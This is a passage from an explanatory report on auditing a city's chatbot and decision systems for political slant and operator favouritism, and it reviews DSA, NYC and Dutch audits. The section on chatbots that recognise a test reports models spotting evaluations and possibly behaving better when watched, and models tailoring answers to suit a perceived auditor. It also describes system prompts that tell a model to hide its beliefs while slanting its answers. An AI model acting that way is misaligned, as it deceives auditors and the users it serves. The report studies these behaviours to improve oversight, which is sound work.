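A model may describe its maker's scandals more favourably than other companies' simply because those scandals are milder, so the auditor also needs to test other developers' models on the same stories. Suppose graders rate answers for favourability from 1 to 5. A model averages 3.5 on its maker's scandals and 3.0 on other companies', while rival models average 3.2 and 3.0. Differences between the stories account for 0.2 of the model's 0.5 gap, and the other 0.3 is partiality. Finke and Casper made this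 kind of correction when they tested models for loyalty to their makers, and also corrected for the effects of the grader and the wording. On a scale where 1 would be total favouritism, they measured 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, and found no reliable effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

A chatbot that favours its operator on one subject may not do so on another. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, with a company named in the question. GPT-5.5 gave no higher an estimate when the company was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when it was Google.

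Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to ask it repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. It is better to use the public website than the API, and to save every reply in full with its date and sources. Testing on a large scale is feasible. During the 2024 US election, researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025).

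Graders need a written rule for each topic and should not know which version or company produced a reply. People from opposing sides can grade a sample by hand, and a model from a different developer can grade the rest if it agrees with them often enough. Slant also needs its own score. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time. Because that figure combines all three, it doesn't show how many of the failures were due to slant.

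The most informative comparison is between the chatbot and the same underlying model without the city's system prompt, because any difference must come from what the city or its vendor added. Comparing the chatbot with its previous version shows change over time. The auditor should also test other developers' chatbots in the same week, because news can change the answers of any chatbot that searches the web. If the police arrest the mayor, for example, they will all describe him less favorably.

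The auditor repeats the test after each announced update and also on a fixed schedule, since a vendor may not announce every change. The auditor should keep some of the questions secret between rounds.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose that on one of the 40 topics, the planned cut in housing payments, 10 of 100 answers favour the city's view before an update and 25 of 100 favour it afterwards. (These figures are invented.) A standard test divides the difference between the two shares by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

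z = (0.25 − 0.10) / √(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.8

Here 0.175 is the share of all 200 answers that favour the city, and 0.825 is the share that do not. A z of 2.8 gives a p-value of about 0.005, which means that if the update had changed nothing, a gap at least this large would appear in about one test in 200.

However, the auditor ran 40 tests. Even if nothing had changed on any topic, the chance that at least one test would show a gap this large would be nearly one in five. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87 per cent. A *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The p-value for housing payments is above that, so on its own it does not establish that the chatbot changed.

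The result doesn't establish that nothing changed, either. The best estimate is a shift of 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points. The sample was too small to detect a shift of this size reliably. If the true shares were 10 and 25 per cent, a test with 100 answers from each version would pass the corrected threshold only about one time in three. The table shows the results the auditor would get from the same shares in larger samples.

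| Answers from each version | Favour the city before | Favour the city after | z | p | Below 0.00125? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 2.8 | 0.005 | No |
| 140 | 14 | 35 | 3.3 | 0.001 | Yes, narrowly |
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 3.9 | 0.00008 | Yes |

Real samples vary, so the auditor should plan for more than the minimum. With about 210 answers from each version, the auditor would detect a true shift of this size 80% of the time, and with about 260, 90% of the time. Finke and Casper used a slightly less strict correction, Holm–Bonferroni, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 40, the next smallest with 0.05 / 39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

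The vendor may have replaced the old version by the time an auditor wants more answers from it. If the auditor saved only 100 answers before the update, even 400 new ones, with 100 favouring the city, would give a p-value of 0.0012, which barely passes. The auditor should therefore collect a large baseline early, or the city's contract should require the vendor to keep the previous version available for testing.

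The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If the 100 answers come from 20 questions asked five times each, three questions that flipped from none of five to all five would account for the whole increase of 15. The auditor would have good evidence about those three questions but very little about the topic as a whole. Asking many different questions a few times each gives a better picture of a topic than asking a few questions many times.

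### Questionnaires and forced answers

Many published studies of chatbots' politics use questionnaires, which are easy to run and repeat. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions to agree or disagree with and converts the answers into a position on an economic scale and a social one. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed much as Washington's politics shifted.

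A chatbot's score on a political test depends heavily on how the tester asks the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models from Google and Alibaba the Political Compass Test in 300 variations. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but changing the instructions, language or answer format moved their scores significantly. A score from a single version of the test may therefore reflect the tester's choices as much as the model's leanings.

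Models also change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three questionnaires and varied only how the person asking described themselves. When the person gave no description, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. The figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when they claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer a person who gave no description wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models lean left under ordinary test conditions, but conclude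 that part of the lean comes from tailoring answers to please the kind of person who runs such tests.

An auditor should ask the same questions while posing as a tenant, as a landlord and as someone who reveals nothing about themselves. If every question sounded as if a lawyer had written it, the auditor would miss a chatbot that explained appeals fully to people who sound like lawyers and only briefly to everyone else.

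A length limit can also make answers one-sided. The Washington Post told several models to answer political questions in no more than 30 words. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that 80 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes a replication in which the author removed the Post's restrictions one after another. The last step also dropped questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

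| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post had asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable. Repeating the questions could not reveal this problem, because the word limit affected every repeat in the same way.

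The low figures in the last row don't prove balance. When two newer models graded GPT-5.5's remaining answers more strictly, 72.6 per cent showed at least some preference for the left, usually while also presenting the right's arguments. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 29.5 per cent. A chatbot can always mention both sides and still always recommend the same one, so the auditor has to score coverage and preference separately.

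### Matched prompts and graded conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presented an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for and against a policy. The grader checks whether the model gives both sides answers of similar depth and quality, whether it acknowledges opposing arguments, and whether it refuses. On the main measure, even-handedness, the scores were:

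| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

This method suits a public body because nobody has to decide which side is right. It would expose a chatbot that wrote three careful paragraphs defending the council's cuts but only a few bullet points against them. It would miss a fault that affects both sides equally, such as never telling anyone that they can appeal.

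Anthropic graded its own model here, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Two rivals' models scored slightly higher than Claude, so the grader did not simply put Claude first. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent among human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they miss the same faults. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one politely said that the issue was complex and never did what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. A city that wants vague answers marked down has to say so in its grading rules.

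The scores are a less reliable comparison between companies than they appear. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It had also trained Claude to have traits much like those the test rewards. That is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it makes the test a less independent check.

OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

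- dismissing the user's opinion
- amplifying the user's anger
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions distorted the answers most. Törnberg and Schimmel found the larger effect when people called themselves conservative, but they measured which party the answers resembled, while OpenAI measured departures from its own standard of objectivity.

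Because the faults are listed separately, the developer can see what to fix, and a city could see whether its chatbot argues for the operator or merely leaves things out. However, OpenAI defined bias, wrote the questions and the reference answers that guided the grader, and used its own model as the grader. OpenAI also excluded web search from the test, and Grok 4 used web search to look for its owner's opinions.

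OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, a rate of 0.01 per cent overall would mean that a tenth of those responses were biased. A city should count only answers to questions on which a slant is possible.

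Both companies have since released newer models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in the Post's test of June 2026, Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57 per cent. GPT-5.5 did so in about 17 per cent. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked in the same order as in Anthropic's test, but the gap between Google and OpenAI was more than 70 points, compared with 8 in the earlier test. The two tests used different models, answer lengths and definitions of balance, so the wider gap does not establish a trend.

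Anthropic's test also covers only the first reply to a short prompt. *PoliticsBench* (2026) has 20 role-playing scenarios with four stages each, which may reveal a leaning that appears only as a conversation develops. A benefits chatbot needs a multi-stage test like this because a resident may ask about appeals only after the chatbot has suggested applying again.

### Public figures and the range of acceptable opinion

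A slant can also show in how a chatbot describes people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. The first prompt, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," didn't ask for an opinion, so it resembled what ordinary users type. In a new conversation, the researchers showed the same model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

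The ratings varied with the language and the developer's country. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. Among American models, Gemini gave more favourable ratings to figures associated with progressive causes, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

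The study's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the opinions of the people who built the models, and they say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences. They compare models only with one another and avoid calling any of them neutral.

Comparing the chatbot with other models can still help detect favouritism. The auditor could ask the city's chatbot and five others to describe the mayor, the opposition leader, the head of the tenants' association and the vendor's chief executive. A separate grader should rate the descriptions, because a slanted model may rate its own flattery as neutral. If the city's chatbot describes the mayor much more favourably than the others do, and nobody else more favourably, the auditor should examine its instructions. The method works badly for people about whom the models have little information. Buyl and colleagues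 checked each description against Wikipedia, and the auditor would need a similar check for local figures.

Some chatbots won't argue for certain opinions. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured the range of political positions that a model will argue for, which they call an Overton window after the term for the ideas that a society finds acceptable. They told models to take on eight extreme political roles and write an essay on each proposition in the Political Compass Test. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the position each essay took, and agreed with human graders about 90 per cent of the time on whether an essay supported the proposition. The share of the political map that a model's essays covered was about 1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 62 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 67 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

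A model with a wide range can still be slanted. Gemini 2.0 Flash would argue for many positions when told to, but its default answers were still well to the left. A narrow range is hard to interpret, because a model that plays a role badly gets the same result as one that refuses. For the benefits chatbot, the auditor could use a simpler version of the test and ask for help arguing that the council should reverse its cut, that the council should keep the cut, and that the cut is unlawful. A chatbot that helps only with the argument for keeping the cut is protecting its operator, even if it refuses the others politely.

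### Detecting a change without defining slant

All of these methods need somebody to decide what a slanted answer looks like. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, avoid that by testing only whether the answers have changed. They borrowed a method that Levin and colleagues had developed to detect copied system prompts, and it works like this:

1. The tester asks a set of open questions several times before a suspected change and several times after it.
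2. A program converts each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The tester averages the numbers in each batch and calculates how similar the two averages are.
4. For every question, a program shuffles the old and new answers together, deals them into two random batches and repeats the calculation. It does this many times.
5. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits are at least as dissimilar as the real one, the tester reports a change.

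Kröger and Barkett tested this method on models whose system prompts they had altered to favour a religion or a conspiracy theory. Some prompts told the model not to state its beliefs but to let them influence its answers indirectly. The researchers also rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian outlook. Across all the experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 altered cases and raised false alarms in 5 of 196 unaltered ones. The questions were general, so the tester did not have to guess which conspiracy theory the prompt promoted.

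The method's sensitivity is also its main weakness. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt could make it flag a change, and a routine update to the model would probably do so too. An auditor who tested 40 topics a week at a threshold of 5 per cent would get about two false alarms each week from an unchanged chatbot. The method doesn't show which way the answers moved, and it can't detect a slant that was there from the start. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, not to training or search. An auditor can still use the method as a cheap first check and send the topics it flags to human graders.

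### What counts as balanced

A test of slant needs a reference point. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that the law or another outside standard can provide one for a system that makes decisions, but that general conversation has no such standard. The benefits chatbot is easier to judge than ChatGPT because the law gives residents a right to appeal by a certain date. An answer that hides that date is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion of the mayor.

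Political topics have no such standard, and every substitute favours somebody. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on parliamentary motions and compared the results with how the parties had voted. An auditor could do the same with council motions, which would base the test on local politics instead of an American questionnaire. But a chatbot that always agreed with the council's majority would be siding with the people who run the city, so the auditor should report how often it agrees with each party.

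A factual answer can also look partisan. Economists have plenty of evidence that tariffs tend to do harm. A chatbot that reports this evidence will seem left-wing while a Republican president favours tariffs, although many Republicans used to cite it too. In the city's case, if 60 per cent of appeals succeed, a chatbot that says so is not slanted against the benefits office. The auditor should check such facts before anyone grades the answers, and score false statements and omissions separately from tone. Readers may still object. Andrew Hall, who studies how people perceive slant in chatbots, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that people might perceive even a purely factual tone as bias.

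### Chatbots that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test. In 94 per cent of the replies to one of Törnberg and Schimmel's questions, the models guessed that the person asking was a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the questions were multiple choice. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude models said they might be being tested, all about news too recent to be in their training data. In some cases this may have made the models look more loyal to Anthropic, because they dismissed bad news about the company as possibly fabricated.

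At all four companies whose models favoured their maker, the newest and most capable model did so least. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be becoming fairer or getting better at spotting tests, or that the pattern may be a coincidence, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

An operator could also recognise the auditor's account and give it better answers than residents get. The auditor can make this harder by using questions that residents have asked, with personal details removed, and by having volunteers send them from their own phones.

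### What a test can show about intent

| Method | What it can reveal | What it leaves open about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A lean under particular conditions | Whether it comes from training, instructions or the wording of the test |
| Matched prompts | Unequal help for opposing sides | Whether anybody wanted the inequality |
| Graded conversations | The form of the slant, such as omission | Whether the developer knew about it |
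| Descriptions of public figures | Unusual kindness to the owner | Whether anyone asked for it |
| Range of opinion | What the chatbot won't argue | Whether a refusal is policy or inability |
| Test for changed answers | That something changed, and roughly when | Who changed what, and why |
| Removing the operator's prompt | Whether the operator's instructions cause the slant | Whether the author foresaw the effect |

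A chatbot's favouritism toward its owner is especially easy to misread as deliberate. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports word-association tests in which a model's apparent identity affected which company and chief executive it linked with good words. A system prompt that merely names the model's maker could therefore produce favouritism that nobody requested.

An auditor can narrow the possible causes by combining methods. Suppose the answers about appeals changed in the second week of March, other chatbots stayed the same, and the change disappears when the auditor removes the city's system prompt. Someone must have edited that prompt in March, and the dated copies that the contract requires will show what they wrote and who approved it. Even if the edit was an accident, the auditor can send the results to the benefits office and test again a month later to see whether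 the office has knowingly left the fault in place.

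## Auditing decision systems and platforms before and after launch

Anyone can ask a city's chatbot questions, but an outsider can't submit invented claims to the city's fraud model or watch a caseworker decide whether to overrule a score. To learn how that model treats people, an auditor needs its files, its settings and time with the staff, and the city controls access to all of them. The law now requires some operators to undergo audits. The first few years of these audits have produced useful findings, but they also show that an audit can easily leave a system's values unexamined.

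### Who can audit, and what they see

| Auditor | Usual access | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own staff | Nearly everything, including unfinished versions | Faults that suit the operator, and aims their managers set |
| A hired firm | Whatever the contract and the client provide | Questions the client did not pay for |
| A regulator | Legal power to demand documents and explanations | Harms its law doesn't cover, and changes between investigations |
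| A state audit office | Government files and officials | The inside of a vendor's model, and systems no agency declared |
| Researchers | Public outputs, and sometimes a platform's data | Why the operator made a choice |
| Journalists | Leaks, records requests, affected people | How common a fault is |

The people with the best access to a system usually depend on its operator for a salary or fee, while those who are free to publish anything have the least access. There are exceptions, such as Amsterdam, which let the newsroom Lighthouse Reports examine its welfare-screening model. Most cities have not given anyone that much access. A regulator has both access and independence but can investigate only a few systems at a time.

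Every auditor compares the system with a standard, and the result depends on where that standard came from. Suppose the city's contract requires the fraud model to find 70 per cent of overpayments and make equally few false accusations in every ethnic group. An auditor confirms both figures and passes the model, although its main aim may serve only the city's budget. Nobody has asked why the model looks only for overpayments, when underpayments deprive claimants of money they are owed. The hospital score that predicted costs instead of illness would have passed the same kind of audit.

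To catch this, the auditor has to examine the standard as well as the system. The audit report could begin with a page naming who approved each target and limit, and record a failure wherever nobody with authority did. Few of the audits now required by law include anything like this.

### Europe's paid audits

Much of the evidence on compulsory audits comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population each month, about 45 million people. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and human rights. They must then reduce those risks, commission an independent audit, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators. The European Commission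 can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

The DSA now covers chatbots too. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*) and has until the end of December to comply.

The DSA covers part of what this kind of oversight needs, because a slanted feed or chatbot could count as a risk to public debate. But the company writes the risk assessment itself. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) note in *Doing Audits Right?* that the system has no place for public participation, although researchers' access to data is a first step toward it.

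At first sight the audits look severe. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in 2024 all of the first 19 audit reports except Wikipedia's contained negative findings. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. KPMG, which is itself one of the auditors, adds that Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion at all because the Commission had so many investigations open. One failed duty can sink a whole report, however, and the results for single duties were much milder:

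| Finding on each duty | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Each column adds up to 100 per cent, so the percentages must exclude duties on which the auditor withheld an opinion. If an auditor stops judging a duty that a platform used to fail, the share of negative findings falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

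The larger weakness is in the standards the auditors apply. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), which reviews most of the first reports, describes how the accounting firm EY audited Facebook. EY copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so Meta decided that handling a complaint in a "timely" way meant within 72 hours. Meta also decided that a user "frequently" posts plainly illegal content if they do so seven times in a year, and that the penalty starts with a 24-hour block. These are value choices that weigh the interests of people who post against those of the people they harm, and EY accepted them as given.

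The firms also declined to judge the algorithms, the part of a platform most likely to be slanted. EY's report on YouTube gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. A reader of these audits can learn whether YouTube's public description of its ranking matches its internal documents, but not whether the ranking favours one side.

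*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors accepted the ages users gave. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figures. On a different duty, TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not get enough evidence about every change to its recommendations. TikTok received the negative conclusions, while the platforms with less candid audit reports passed. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence.

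One recommended way to audit a platform is to run simulated accounts and record what it shows them. Reading documents isn't enough, because a platform's own explanations can be wrong. An earlier study found that TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to certain test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

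The auditors have a reasonable defence. The duties are new and vague, and an accounting firm that invented its own definition of healthy public debate would be making a value choice with even less authority than Meta. Holznagel would accept some disagreement between auditors if that is what it takes to get the law interpreted at all. It would be better if the Commission consulted the public and published minimum standards, and if auditors said where no standard exists. In the meantime, publishing the companies' own definitions has some value, since outsiders can now dispute the 72 hours.

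### What enforcement did at X

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, recounts that only one of the first 19 audit reports, by X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Among other gaps, FTI found that X had not properly examined how its content recommendations affected those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which issued no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

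BDO was following guidance from an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, the firms that did 17 of the first 19 audits. The group argues that auditors can skip a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason, and counts the practice among the most serious gaps. It has the perverse effect that opening an investigation removes the independent audit from the matters that worried the regulator.

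Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some EU rules on financial audits require it. But only X and AliExpress changed auditors after the first round, and X replaced a critical firm with one it could predict would stay silent. Platforms could not make such a switch if the regulator chose their auditors and they only paid the bill.

X also decided what its risk assessments covered. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found no mention of Grok in X's three annual reports, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including at least 23,000 images of children. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". The DSA requires an extra assessment before a company launches a feature that could seriously change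 its risks. In January 2026, the European Commission began to investigate whether X had made one for Grok. It also extended an inquiry into how X manages the risks of its recommendations (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Commission has so far punished X only on narrower grounds. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for misleading paid checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The decision doesn't settle whether the feed is slanted, but the finding on researchers matters because outsiders can't measure slant without data. X, xAI and Musk each went to court over the fine in February 2026, as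 heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reports.

In July the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access and to stop banning them from automatically collecting public data. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have it audited. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. By then, more than three years will have passed since the investigation began, far longer than the few weeks of a national election campaign.

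Researchers at recognised institutions can also apply for data that platforms don't publish, under rules the Commission adopted in July 2025. This data might help explain why X's feed ranks posts as it does, which the experiment on its users couldn't show. Journalists who don't belong to a research institution can't apply.

The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's recommendations break the law by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). But when Liberties, a civil-liberties group, compared the first two rounds of the companies' own reports, it found no meaningful progress in how platforms deal with threats to public debate and elections.

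### New York City's hiring tools

New York City tried a much narrower audit. Under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless somebody has audited it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* adds that information about the audit must be public and that candidates must receive notice. The main measure is simple:

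impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women to an interview, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might lose a case under ordinary discrimination law. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only this kind of bias, and only by race and gender. They don't examine what the tool counts as a good candidate. A tool that selected people unlikely to ask for a pay rise could have perfect ratios while serving only the employer.

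*Null Compliance* looked at 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer that hasn't published an audit may not use such a tool, may have used its wide discretion under the law to decide that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an applicant can't tell which.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it called that enforcement "ineffective". A software vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the figures:

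| What the Comptroller checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems the city found at 32 companies | 1 |
| Potential problems the Comptroller found at the same companies | At least 17 |
| Complaints the city received in two years | 2 |
| Test calls to the city's helpline that reached the right place | 3 of 12 |

Job applicants often don't know that an employer has used AI on them, according to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a better explanation for there being only two complaints in a city of more than eight million people than that the tools were harmless. The city had relied on complaints even though these applicants had no way of knowing they had grounds to complain. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

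### When governments audit themselves

State audit offices can question officials and read government files, and the agencies they audit cannot replace them with a more lenient firm. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used. Three met all its basic requirements. The other six had faults ranging from weak control over the algorithm's performance to possible bias and data leaks. The police had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias. The office that handles identity documents had outsourced an algorithm for judging passport photographs and could not determine for itself whether the algorithm worked properly.

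That last finding is close to value capture by a vendor, since an office that can't check an algorithm can't have approved the choices inside it. But the court selected only nine systems from a much larger number, so the two-thirds failure rate is weak evidence about the rest. The court also needs to know which systems exist. Its 2024 survey of central government found 433 AI systems, and agencies had entered only about 5 per cent of them in the public register.

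Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a state audit of the New York City government's AI. The audit found that risk assessments were partly voluntary and that the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they used, so an agency can leave out a tool it wants to hide.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The body sends the result to the national regulator but doesn't need its approval.

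For the city's fraud model, the section on harm would have to state that honest claimants may lose income while under investigation, but not how many such cases are too many. The Act's preamble suggests, but does not require, involving representatives of affected groups. In similar cases, a public body may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. A city could go beyond these requirements by having a claimants' group comment on the draft assessment and by naming the councillors who accepted the remaining harm.

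### What to check after launch

An audit before launch covers the system only as it was when audited. Staff, vendors and developers later change it, and the claims it processes change too. The city therefore needs five more sources of evidence, each of which can also show what the operator cares about.

The simplest safeguard is a public notice of every change to the model, the threshold or the instructions, giving the date, the reason and the person who approved it. Each edit may be defensible on its own, but if eleven out of twelve make the appeal form harder to find, together they show a preference. Notices must also cover the end of a system's use. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register, says that the city's model for screening welfare applications went out of use in September 2023. Two years later, the entry still repeated fairness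 claims from before the trial and did not explain why the model's use had ended.

Logs let an auditor reconstruct a decision. For the fraud model, each record should hold the input data, the model version, the score and the threshold. For the chatbot, it should hold the question, the reply, the documents it retrieved and the version of the system prompt. An auditor can then check whether tenants and landlords got equally full answers. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That is too short for benefits, where a dispute can begin years later, as people who received Robodebt letters discovered. But keeping poor people's questions about their debts for that long is also a risk, so the city should remove names early and let only the auditor see the full text.

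Records of overrides show whether staff really make the decisions. If caseworkers accept 99 per cent of the model's flags after a median of 40 seconds each, the human check is probably a formality, although a very accurate model could produce the same acceptance rate. The auditor can tell which is true by mixing in old claims that the model wrongly flagged and counting how many of these errors the caseworkers catch. It also helps to compare the rules for overriding the model in each direction. If a manager requires a written explanation for clearing a flagged claimant but not for investigating an unflagged one, it is easier for caseworkers to investigate people than to clear them.

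Everyone affected by a decision should get a reason specific enough to dispute. A claimant who is told "We counted £400 a month in earnings from a job you left in March" can check that and may have the letter that disproves it, while "Your application did not meet our criteria" gives them nothing to check. Outsiders can also learn from these reasons which facts the operator treats as decisive. Appeals must go to a person who can change the outcome and who doesn't lose by doing so.

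Appeals alone are a poor measure of how often the system is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the office refuses 10,000 claims in a year. Of those claimants, 300 appeal and 180 win. The city could report that only 1.8 per cent of its refusals were overturned, and its critics could answer that it was wrong in 60 per cent of the cases anybody examined. Neither figure is the error rate. To estimate it, the auditor draws 200 refusals at random from the 9,700 that nobody appealed and has independent caseworkers decide them again. If they find 30 mistakes, that is 15 per cent, and the estimate for the whole year is:

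180 + (0.15 × 9,700) = 1,635 wrongful refusals

About 16 per cent of refusals were wrong, and the appeals process corrected only about one in nine of them. With a sample of 200, the error rate among claims nobody appealed is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Even the lower end would mean that nearly a thousand people wrongly lost money and never appealed. An operator that pays for a model to find overpayments but refuses to pay for such a sample shows that it wants to find overpayments but not wrongful refusals.

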